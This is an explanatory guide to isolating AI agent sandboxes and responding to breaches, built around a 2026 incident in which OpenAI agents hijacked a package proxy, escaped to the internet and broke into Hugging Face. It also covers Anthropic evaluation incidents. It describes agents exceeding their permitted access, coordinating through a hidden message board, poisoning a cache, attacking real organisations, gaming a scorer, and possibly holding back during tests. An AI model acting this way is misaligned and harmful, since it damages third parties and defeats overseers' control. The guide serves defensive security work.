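# Securing sandboxed AI training environments and responding when an agent breaks in

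## The parts of a training sandbox and the 2026 intrusion in outline

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a command line, a browser or programs it writes itself. Developers train and test agents by giving them tasks on a computer, which they confine because it will run code that no person has read. This confined environment is called a sandbox. Programmers have built sandboxes for decades, but an agent's sandbox is awkward to build because the agent needs software to do its work, and most software comes from the internet, which the sandbox should keep out of reach.

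A common compromise is a package proxy, an internal service that fetches software packages from public sources, stores them and hands them out so that the sandboxes never have to contact the outside themselves. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of its package proxy, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Partway through, OpenAI discovered the break-in at the proxy, closed the flaw it knew about and rebuilt the service, but agents were on the internet again within two days. Most of the practical choices in this field depend on whether it is ever enough to fix only the flaw that an intruder used.

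### Why an agent needs a computer

Agents learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. During each attempt, the model writes a command, the sandbox executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which then writes the next command. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandbox system at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists four sources for the score: exit codes (the numbers by which programs report success or failure), printed output, the share of tests that pass, and a checker written for the task. An evaluation works in much the same way but uses the scores only to measure the model. A single training or evaluation job is called a run, and it may start thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox.

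The computer must be fairly complete. *Sandman* (2026), which describes Amazon's sandbox service, says that the environment needs software specific to the task and must keep its files and processes from one command to the next. An agent repairing a bug in a scientific library needs that library, its compiler and its tests, and if it installs a missing component at step ten, the component must still be there at step forty. If something the task requires is missing, the agent cannot do the task, but the run may still score its attempt. Two of the earliest events at OpenAI began when the agent needed a file that it could not get.

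Scale makes all this harder. Amazon's engineers tested their service with a burst of 10,000 sandbox requests, which it filled in 308 seconds. At DeepSeek, a single machine can hold up to 800 small virtual machines or 3,200 containers, because a sandbox sits idle while the model generates its next action. Packing sandboxes this densely saves money, but it also means that code that escapes one sandbox may end up on a machine with hundreds or thousands of others.

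### The parts around the agent

Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines. A container is a group of programs that the operating system keeps apart from the rest of the machine, with its own files and its own view of the network. All the containers on a machine normally share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape from any of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so code inside it must get through another layer to reach the real machine. MicroVMs are virtual machines stripped down to start quickly. A user-space kernel, which falls between a container and a virtual machine, is a program that handles a container's requests itself so that few of them reach the real kernel. The sandbox service in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) started with a user-space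 kernel alone and later switched some of its sandboxes to microVMs, partly because these behave more like ordinary Linux.

The machine that runs a sandbox is its host. A cluster is a group of hosts managed by one scheduler, usually Kubernetes, which decides where each sandbox starts and stores secrets for the programs it runs. Intruders want administrator access to the cluster because it lets them start a program on any host in it. Each sandbox starts from an image, a packed copy of the files it needs. Images, like packages, come from a registry, so they are a second way for software to enter the sandbox.

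The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026, describes how OpenAI set up its sandboxes. Its researchers used a container service that gave every run isolated containers with a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. Engineers controlled the network separately from the container, and the rules varied with the workload. Some tasks had no internet or tools, while others had limited access to web browsing or packages. The containers got packages through Artifactory, a package proxy made by the software company JFrog and hosted by OpenAI. Some workloads got web pages through a web cache, a service that fetches internet content under central rules.

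The package proxy must be able to reach the internet to fetch new packages, and the sandboxes must be able to reach the proxy. A sandbox may therefore have no egress (network traffic that leaves an environment) of its own but still be able to reach a service that does. An agent that reaches the internet through such a service has indirect access. Server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets a caller make a server fetch addresses of the caller's choosing, makes this easy, and on a package proxy it amounts to an internet connection. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about when someone first exploits it.

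A credential is anything that proves identity or permission, such as a password, token, key or certificate. Many services issue signed tokens that state the holder's rights, and anyone who has the signing key can make valid ones. OpenAI gave many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential.

The last part is the logs. An agent's transcript records its commands and its written reasoning, or chain of thought. The proxy, the hosts, the cluster and the identity service each keep their own records. OpenAI wanted its network controls to show, among other things, which model had done what, but when thousands of callers use the same credential, the proxy's records are little help in identifying which one made a request.

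### Why a run may go without safeguards

Released products have protections separate from the sandbox. OpenAI's include classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, system prompts (standing instructions) that encourage an agent to stay within bounds, and an automatic reviewer, another model that checks risky actions before they run. Research runs often omit these protections. ExploitGym, the benchmark at the centre of the 2026 intrusion, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, so with the classifiers on, its results would mostly show how well the classifiers work. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement about the intrusion that it switched the classifiers off to estimate the models' maximal ability. Those estimates help it decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

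The argument is stronger for classifiers than for the rest. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, which OpenAI ran itself, the rate could fall to under one percent of its earlier level when the agents had the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). Still, an instruction to stay within bounds is easy to add, and it is not obvious why a test of exploitation skill has to leave it out, unless the instruction also makes the model worse at the legitimate task.

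When nothing checks an agent's actions and the model does not refuse, the sandbox and the services around it must withstand an attack without other safeguards.

### The OpenAI intrusion, April to July 2026

The dates and times that follow are OpenAI's, in UTC.

The earliest trace is a file that agents wrote to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task with links to Google Drive but no internet access to open them. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own. These notes formed the message board, an unsanctioned channel inside a service that all the agents could reach.

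On 26 May, agents used a server-side request forgery flaw to make Artifactory fetch outside addresses, which gave them indirect internet access. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used a different flaw to turn an ordinary credential into an administrator's, and created administrator accounts for themselves. A security alert on 27 June did not stop the run, and by 29 June the agents were running commands on Artifactory through plugins they had installed.

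Late on 4 July the volume of agent activity brought Artifactory down. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account and the plugins, took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again, and by that afternoon they had started a new message board. On 9 July they took control of an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had published on the internet, and used it as their base outside OpenAI. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, all with write permission, and posted them on the board.

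The Hugging Face breach began on 11 July. At 04:38 a production server there returned its own secrets to an agent, and at 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a production server. Less than 13 hours after that command, agents had administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters. They copied production credentials, private benchmark files and, on 13 July, source code. That day agents also broke into the rebuilt Artifactory through another flaw, which let them run code on it, and stole its signing key.

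Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion, but did not know whose agents were responsible. At 12:03 on 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by identities linked to Artifactory. The same day agents became administrators of an OpenAI research cluster, and at 17:37 responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found among the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach. From this, the two companies recognised that they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

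### Who saw what

The first account of the intrusion, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), is dated 16 July and describes an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model, with more than 17,000 recorded events. A long technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, followed at the end of July. The software developer Simon Willison noted its release on 28 July and called it extremely detailed (Willison, 2026). In the timeline's summary, which appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark. Hugging Face could examine its own servers and recovered logs from the agents' outside base, but it relied on what OpenAI had published for the escape from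 OpenAI's sandbox.

Only OpenAI could trace the whole path, and its own agents did the damage. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate the key findings, but as an expert assisting OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI's account also changed as its investigation went on. In July it wrote that the models had worked their way through its research environment to a machine with internet access. In the August report, the main way out is Artifactory itself, making requests on the agents' behalf. Where the versions differ, the later one deserves more trust. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the August version in plainer language. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) broadly agrees with the report on the sequence of events, but it isn't an independent check because its chronology is drawn from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security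 conference.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the closest thing to an outside investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. It did not cover the earlier training episodes or the takeover of OpenAI's own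 cluster.

Wijk and colleagues have strong evidence of what the agents did and thought, but they rely on the two companies for what happened inside the servers. They disagree with Hugging Face about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, because the agents had already found a way to produce the answers and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence on this point because they had access to the agents' reasoning. However, there was too much material to read by hand, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about five percent of the attackers. They list errors that the analysis agents made.

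*Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (27 July 2026, updated 5 August) is the account from JFrog, which makes Artifactory. JFrog reports that it fixed the flaws for all customers and that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. It concludes that speed of repair now matters most, a lesson it has reasons to favor as a vendor. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, because the repair had not closed every way of making it send requests. JFrog's advice to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach has held up better.

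The link between the two companies' incidents is better supported than much of the rest of the account, because the records of two companies with different interests match. Hugging Face had replaced the same credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the outside storage account that the agents used.

### The order of the work

Before anything goes wrong, a team isolates the machine and its network so that escaped code can't reach anything useful. The team also supplies packages without opening access to the internet.

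The response starts with an alert. Someone has to notice the intrusion and stop the run. The team then preserves the evidence before making repairs, because repairs can destroy it. Rebuilding Artifactory in July cleared the message board from the live service, leaving the preserved storage as the only record of what had been there. Next, the team revokes credentials so they stop working, or rotates them, which also puts new ones in their place. For each damaged system, it can patch the known flaw, rebuild the system from clean sources, or replace the component or the design with another. Last, it decides whether the model, the tasks and the results are fit to use again.

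Real incidents do not follow this order neatly. On 19 and 20 July, OpenAI's responders stopped runs, deleted accounts and cut network traffic within hours of each other. But the order matters, for a reason that is easy to miss under pressure. An intruder may have left a foothold, which is anything that allows a return, such as an account, a plugin, a stolen key or a changed file. If a team issues new keys while a foothold remains on the server that stores them, the intruder can collect the new keys as well.

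## Isolating the machine and the network

Code in a sandbox can reach any service its network connection allows and, if it takes control of that service, whatever the service can reach. Before choosing containers or firewalls, a team needs a diagram of everything an agent could reach this way.

### Drawing a reach map

To build the map, the team starts with the sandbox and lists every service it can contact, then everything those services can contact, and repeats this for each new addition until a round adds nothing. The team treats the whole set as reachable. In symbols, R₀ contains only the sandbox, and Rₖ₊₁ is Rₖ plus everything that any member of Rₖ can contact. The round in which something first appears is its distance from the sandbox, in steps.

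An example system has six parts, including a results store, which keeps the files a run produces. Its metadata service is an address inside the cloud provider's network where a machine can look up facts about itself, often including temporary credentials for the cloud account. Administrators use the cloud control interface to create machines and change network rules.

| Part | What it can contact |
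|---|---|
| Sandbox | Package proxy, results store |
| Results store | Nothing |
| Package proxy | Internet, metadata service |
| Metadata service | Cloud control interface, through the credentials it hands out |
| Cloud control interface | Everything, including the internet |
| Internet | Outside the team's control |

The sandbox can reach the proxy and the results store in one step, the internet and the metadata service in two, and the cloud control interface in three. Its settings would still correctly show no direct internet connection.

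If the team now blocks the proxy from contacting the internet, the sandbox can still get there by a longer, four-step route. Credentials from the metadata service give access to the cloud control interface, which can be used to create a new way out. If the team also blocks the proxy's path to the metadata service, the sandbox can reach only the proxy and the results store, and someone has to get packages to the proxy another way.

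Besides connecting over the network, services can be linked when one holds a credential for another, or when they share a machine or storage. Shared storage is easy to forget because it links sandboxes that have no network connection to each other. The message board in Artifactory depended on this kind of link.

On 9 July, according to OpenAI, two agents working separately gained administrator control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked that connection as designed, but this gave little protection because the agent reached the internet through Artifactory instead.

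In a large company almost everything eventually connects to everything else, so a strict map may show the whole company as reachable. The distances on the map still help a team decide what to secure first. In the example, every route out runs through the package proxy, so a team with only one week should work on the proxy rather than the cloud control interface. The method also assumes that an agent can take over any service it can contact. This is more plausible than it may seem, since OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory within about two months.

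In November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. Its first key action is to work out how agents could misuse their tools, permissions or network access. That analysis is also useful after a break-in. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that isolating a single host may not stop an agent that works through many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

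### Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

The map should include machines as well as services, because an agent that takes control of a shared kernel controls every container on the host, whatever the network rules are. Some kinds of sandbox expose the host more than others.

| Kind of sandbox | What it shares with the host | What a kernel flaw can cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The whole kernel | The host and every other container on it | Lowest: close to full speed, and ordinary software works |
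| Container with a user-space kernel | The kernel, but only for the few requests passed on to it | Usually little, unless the agent also breaks the user-space kernel | Slower when programs make many small requests; some software fails |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines | That one virtual machine, unless the agent also breaks the hypervisor | More memory, fewer sandboxes per machine, slower start |

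An ordinary container shares the host's Linux kernel, which handles hundreds of different system calls, and a flaw in how it handles any one of them may let code in the container take over the host.

A user-space kernel puts most of those mistakes out of the agent's reach. It slows programs that open many small files or start many processes, because each request takes a longer path, but it barely affects programs that mostly do arithmetic. Compatibility is a more annoying problem, and was part of Beam's reason for switching some sandboxes to microVMs. A user-space kernel doesn't imitate all of Linux, so a compiler or debugger may fail for reasons unrelated to the task. This matters more in training than elsewhere, because a broken tool makes a task impossible, and agents facing impossible tasks are the ones that look for other routes.

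An agent that exploits a kernel flaw inside a virtual machine still needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach the host, and the hypervisor is a much smaller program than Linux. NVIDIA advises developers who run coding agents to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's by using a microVM, a full virtual machine or a Kata container (a container that runs inside its own small virtual machine). By DeepSeek's figures, however, a machine holds only a quarter as many small virtual machines as containers. Many rented cloud servers are already virtual machines, and some do not allow another one inside them.

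The protection depends on giving each sandbox its own virtual machine. If fifty containers share one, a kernel flaw inside it exposes all fifty.

For training runs of capable agents, the virtual machine seems worth using despite the fourfold loss of density. The alternative is to rely on the Linux kernel having no exploitable flaw, and the events of 19 July show how that can fail.

### From container to host to cluster on 19 July

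On that day, agents noticed that their host machine ran a Linux kernel with a recent, publicly known flaw. They used it to escape a container and, at 15:59, to gain administrator access to the host. At 16:35, agents used credentials belonging to the cluster's controllers to start a program with full privileges and access to a host's files. They gained administrator access to the whole cluster and, in the process, read stored secrets and obtained tokens for several of OpenAI's cloud services. They also created load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers, in OpenAI's public cloud. These may have exposed a small part of the internal research infrastructure to traffic from the internet.

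The agents broke out of a container that belonged to Artifactory, a service they could contact and had already taken over more than once. A rule that every agent must run in a virtual machine would not have stopped this step, because Artifactory was not an agent's sandbox. Any service that the sandboxes can reach therefore needs isolation as strong as theirs, and its host should run nothing else of value.

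The kernel flaw was already public, and a patched kernel would have closed this route. But patching only helps against flaws that have been reported. Running Artifactory in a virtual machine would have required the agents to find a second flaw, and a host holding credentials with fewer privileges would have given them less access once they reached it. Both measures would also help against kernel flaws that are still unknown.

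### Controlling the network

Isolating the machine does not stop an agent from misusing connections that the sandbox is allowed to make. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report* on 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Each run took place in a virtual machine with the internet deliberately left open so that agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing the code. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, since the open internet connection already let it reach these targets.

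The basic rule is to deny network connections by default and allow only those on a short list. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the recommended technical controls include a strict allowlist of destinations, a monitored gateway for any remaining access, and infrastructure that is deleted after one job. Single-use machines help because an intruder cannot keep a foothold between runs. The agencies also tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

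An allowlist of destinations is not enough, because any permitted site that stores files or runs programs for its users can serve as a route to the rest of the internet. On 26 May, in a run unrelated to the later breach, OpenAI's agents had limited web access through the web cache. They used Hugging Face credentials they had found on the internet to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face, which fetched other pages for them. The gateway therefore has to control what a request does as well as where it goes. At the least it should refuse uploads and logins, and for most tasks it could serve saved copies of pages instead of making live requests.

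One set of network rules can run on the sandbox's host and another at the edge of the cluster. If the first fails, the second should still refuse the connection. This protects much less if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose each layer is misconfigured one time in a hundred. If the causes are unrelated, both are open together about one time in ten thousand. If a tenth of each layer's faults come from a shared cause, such as a common template or the same administrator account, that rises tenfold, to about one time in a thousand. The real figure is probably worse, because agents search for openings and try again after a refusal.

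To keep the two layers independent, different people should maintain them, with different credentials and preferably different software. Two products that read a firewall rule from the same file form a single layer.

**A workload should not be able to change its own network boundaries.** On 9 July, the agent was administrator of its virtual machine but was still refused a direct connection to the internet, which suggests that the control was somewhere outside the machine. An agent that becomes administrator of its sandbox can change any rules enforced inside it. The load balancers of 19 July are the same problem on a larger scale, because the agents had credentials for the system that sets the network boundaries. No credential that a sandbox or its services could obtain should allow anyone to create gateways, change firewall rules or publish a service to the internet.

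A separate rule should block access to cloud metadata services, because any program on the machine can usually query them and the response may include credentials. In the Hugging Face breach, agents' scripts on production servers collected temporary credentials this way. A sandbox has no need to contact the metadata service, and a package proxy has little need to.

A cluster also gives each program a service account, an identity whose rights may be wide or narrow. Two episodes from the same breach show the difference. One agent used a compromised server's service account to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret it listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations and gained administrator-equivalent, though read-only, access to a cluster's inventory. Another agent, on a different server, obtained credentials that let it read details of one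 host and one group of containers, but the cluster denied its requests for wider lists and for secrets. The agents and credentials differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it illustrates how a narrow account can limit what an intruder does after getting in.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload on its research container service to run in a microVM and, at first, denied all of them outbound network access. It sharply reduced connections to the web cache, deleted the private network links that led to it, and stopped anyone from creating load balancers that face the internet. It also blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory, which it later removed from the service.

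The ban on outbound traffic was by itself a smaller change than it sounds, because the agents' sandboxes already had no direct internet access. It was stronger than the old rule because the agents lost Artifactory and most of the web cache at the same time, so it covered indirect access as well. The ban was an emergency measure. A sandbox with no packages and no network can do only the tasks whose software is already in its image.

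In August OpenAI described a more permanent design, based on the assumption that an agent may take over any single workload, service or host. High-risk code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. Technical controls block the sandboxes' direct and indirect internet access, except for a cached internet service for specific workflows. Other research workloads may also use that service, and OpenAI decides case by case whether they may fetch live pages. OpenAI plans to isolate, restrict or replace any service that the sandboxes can still contact.

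This design would protect against an intrusion like the one in 2026 better than the July repair did, because most of it does not depend on which flaw the agents used. The item about supporting services matters most, since the agents got out through Artifactory on 8 July and used it to get into the cluster on 19 July. However, OpenAI described much of the design as work in progress and gave no test results. The cached internet service also resembles Artifactory, because sandboxes can contact it and it has some connection to the outside. It is safer than Artifactory if it provides only saved copies, but about as risky if it fetches pages on request.

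### An open path that nobody had checked

Any of these controls can be documented but missing from the machine. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search. On 23 July, the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began using agents to search the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July it had found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

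All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside partner, built the environments.

In the most serious case, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not get to its intended target, found the real company instead, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including a security company's scanner. The model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application using well-known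 methods. It stopped when it worked out that the system was real.

Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the environment, and a misconfiguration left the machines connected to the internet while the prompts told the models that they had no access. The models did not find a new flaw or break out of any containment. Anthropic wrote that checking every internet path before the evaluations started would have helped to expose the problem sooner. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

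OpenAI disclosed a similar case in an Irregular environment, and Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue, according to *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary column in SC Media. Irregular's mistake had affected at least two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure the chance that an agent with an open path will attack someone, because the total includes many runs with no open path. The count was also too low. While collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then ran a two-stage search over about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access,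 such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The count of four incidents is much more reliable than the first count, though it still depends on a model's judgement of other models' transcripts.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had good reason to think they were in a simulation. After a longer study it concluded that their reasoning had leaned towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Both conclusions can be true, but the second is the one sandbox builders can act on. Looking for a flaw the agents had exploited would not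 have helped, because there was none to fix.

### Testing the seal before each run

Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox should have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the model, with the keys for that connection kept outside the sandbox. Reading the settings is a useful start, but the settings show only the intended restrictions. A better check is to run a probe, a small program that tries to do what the agent must not be able to do, inside a sandbox identical to the agent's, with the same image, network and credentials.

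Most of the probe's attempts have to fail. It tries to

- open a connection to an outside address, by name and by number;
- query the cloud metadata service;
- contact the cluster's control interface and the host;
- contact another sandbox, or leave a file in shared storage that another sandbox can read;
- make each permitted service fetch an address outside the permitted list.

If any attempt succeeds, the run does not start. The last attempt comes directly from the reach map, and most teams would leave it out.

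A failed connection attempt doesn't prove that the sandbox is sealed, because every test will also fail if the probe is broken or the whole network is down. So the probe must also make connections that have to succeed, such as one to the package proxy, and the team should sometimes run it in an environment they know is open to confirm that it detects the access. A firewall may also let a request out and block only the reply, in which case the probe reports a failure even though data has left. To catch this, the team needs its own server outside the boundary to record whatever arrives.

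The check also has to continue after the run starts, because networks change. OpenAI says gaps often appear through several unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looked important for security. It plans to use automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work, and decoys that raise an alarm when something touches them.

Failed probes don't prove that an environment is sealed, because they cover only the paths someone thought to test. On 6 July, about twelve hours after OpenAI brought the rebuilt Artifactory online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, agents got out through the same service.

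For this reason Anthropic also asks evaluators to have the tested model attack the sandbox. The model first studies the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally the whole test happens inside a second sandbox, to contain the model if it escapes the first. Because evaluations may involve hundreds or thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends long testing beforehand, to have some chance of finding the weaknesses that many attempts would reveal. The US agencies make a similar recommendation, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, but say operators should use AI systems to attack their own controls only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

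Having the model attack the sandbox in a rehearsal is probably the best method available, but a model that holds back will make the sandbox look stronger than it is. Using a different capable model as a second attacker reduces that risk, though it costs more.

Finally, the results of each probe should be stored with the records of the run, along with the environment's version and network settings. The SC Media column points out that a customer might ask an evaluator months later whether their runs used a configuration that turned out to be wrong. With these records, the evaluator could look up the answer. Anthropic had to search transcripts instead, and its first search missed the runs from January because it had not known that they could reach the internet.

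## Supplying software packages without opening the internet

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but its agents got out through the service that supplied their packages. A team that wants to close this route has to supply software another way, and the method it chooses affects both what an agent can reach and which tasks it can do.

### What happens during an installation

Suppose an agent needs pandas, a Python library for working with tables. It runs a package manager, a program that finds and installs packages.

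1. The package manager asks the proxy which versions of pandas exist. It contacts the proxy because the sandbox's settings name the proxy instead of the public registry.
2. The proxy checks the caller's credential and whether it gives the right to read that collection of packages.
3. The proxy looks in its own storage for the list of versions. If the list is too old, it asks the public registry for a new one.
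4. The package manager picks a version and asks for the file.
5. If the proxy has the file, it hands it over. If not, it downloads the file from the public registry, keeps a copy and passes it on.
6. The package manager may check the file against a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. It then unpacks the file and repeats the process for every package that pandas needs.

The next sandbox that asks for pandas gets the stored copy. JFrog's *How Remote Repositories Work* gives the same sequence for Artifactory in outline.

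The setting in step 1 doesn't confine anything. *Arctic-SWE*, a 2026 report on training coding agents, points out that the model can see and remove such settings, so the network itself has to block every other destination. The report's sandboxes could contact only the training system and a package proxy.

The proxy needs internet access because the packages agents will want aren't known in advance. According to JFrog's manual page *Remote Repositories*, the store starts empty and fills only as clients make requests. The proxy needs storage so that thousands of sandboxes don't each download the same file from the internet. It needs accounts because a company usually runs one proxy for many teams, some of which upload private packages, and because a few people must administer it. It may also hold the company's credentials for outside registries, and an optional Artifactory setting lets it send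 them to any address a registry redirects it to.

### How each part became a weakness

The proxy fetches files from the internet, and a request forgery flaw removes the limit on which addresses it will fetch. INCIBE (2026), Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one such flaw in Artifactory. Anyone installing packages from one type of repository needs permission to read it, and that permission alone was enough to make the service request unintended addresses and return the responses.

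The accounts failed because Artifactory issues its own tokens, and a missing check in that process let OpenAI's agents make themselves administrators. Besides installing plugins, they could then have bypassed any filter on which packages the service offers, since those filters apply only to ordinary users, according to JFrog's manual.

Agents used the package service's storage as a message board. They didn't need a flaw to create the first board, because their shared credential let them write files. After OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter rules, Wijk and colleagues found that agents started another board using only the permissions needed to install packages. As the researchers understand it, JFrog did not explicitly design Artifactory to keep users' activity apart. Agents could see other agents' package requests in the cache before any of them tried to communicate, and one noted in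 its reasoning that this was important. INCIBE also lists a flaw, published in 2026, that let users with limited access write to restricted internal areas.

When someone downloads a package through a caching proxy, a request for anything new changes what the proxy stores, and other users may be able to see the change.

The cache also failed in a way that could have affected other machines. Artifactory stores container images as well as packages, and agents used a flaw in its image storage to save their own image under the name of a trusted one from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to make the target machine in their task start from their image, which would have given them control of it without the exploit they were supposed to write. Any such target that OpenAI's systems started or restarted afterwards could have fetched the false image and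 run it automatically, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

JFrog has fixed the flaws that OpenAI reported, but similar flaws keep appearing. The public vulnerability database GCVE (2024) lists an earlier cache poisoning flaw in Artifactory, and MITRE's *Potential package cache integrity issue in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) describes another from the month after the intrusion. In September the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) passed on reports that attackers were already exploiting a further Artifactory flaw. Even a fully patched proxy still fetches and stores packages and issues tokens, so removing the functions that sandboxes don't need protects against undiscovered flaws in them.

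### Six ways to supply packages

The methods below run from most to least exposed.

| Method | What an agent can still reach | Research it hinders | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct registry access | Everything on the registries, including later releases of the software it is working on; uploads too, unless a filter stops them | Almost none | Very little |
| Live caching proxy | The same packages and traces of other agents; the whole internet if the proxy has a fetching flaw | Almost none | Running and patching a complex server |
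| Proxy limited to named registries and read-only requests | Those registries; more only if a separate filter also fails | Tasks that download from code hosts or project websites | Keeping lists of hosts and paths, and handling exceptions |
| Frozen mirror filled by a separate one-way process | Packages that someone chose beforehand | Work that needs an unexpected or very new package | Regular refreshes and retesting of tasks |
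| Packages built into the sandbox image | Files in its own sandbox | Open-ended work whose needs appear partway through | Building and storing an image for each task or group of tasks |
| No installation at all | The standard tools in one common image | Anything that needs a specialised library | Almost none |

Benchmarks still give agents near-direct access to package sources. *BixBench3* (2026), which tests agents on computational biology, lets them freely use about a dozen public sources, including ones for Python, R and operating-system packages, through a proxy that allows only approved hosts. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build whole software projects, leaves the network open while the agent works. It then runs the tests in a fresh container that lacks the agent's installations and may have no network access. This forces the agent to write down what its project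 needs, but it does not confine the agent while it works.

The relay program on Hugging Face exposed a weakness in lists of permitted hosts. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a benchmark system whose filter checks where a connection goes but not what it carries, so permitting a domain opens the whole service. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which presents a system for controlling coding agents, notes that under ordinary connection rules, installing a package can look the same as sending stolen data to an attacker, because both are encrypted connections to some address. To tell them apart, a filter has to inspect the type of request, the full address and the content. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on a real public registry, and a filter that refused uploads could have stopped it even with that registry on the permitted list.

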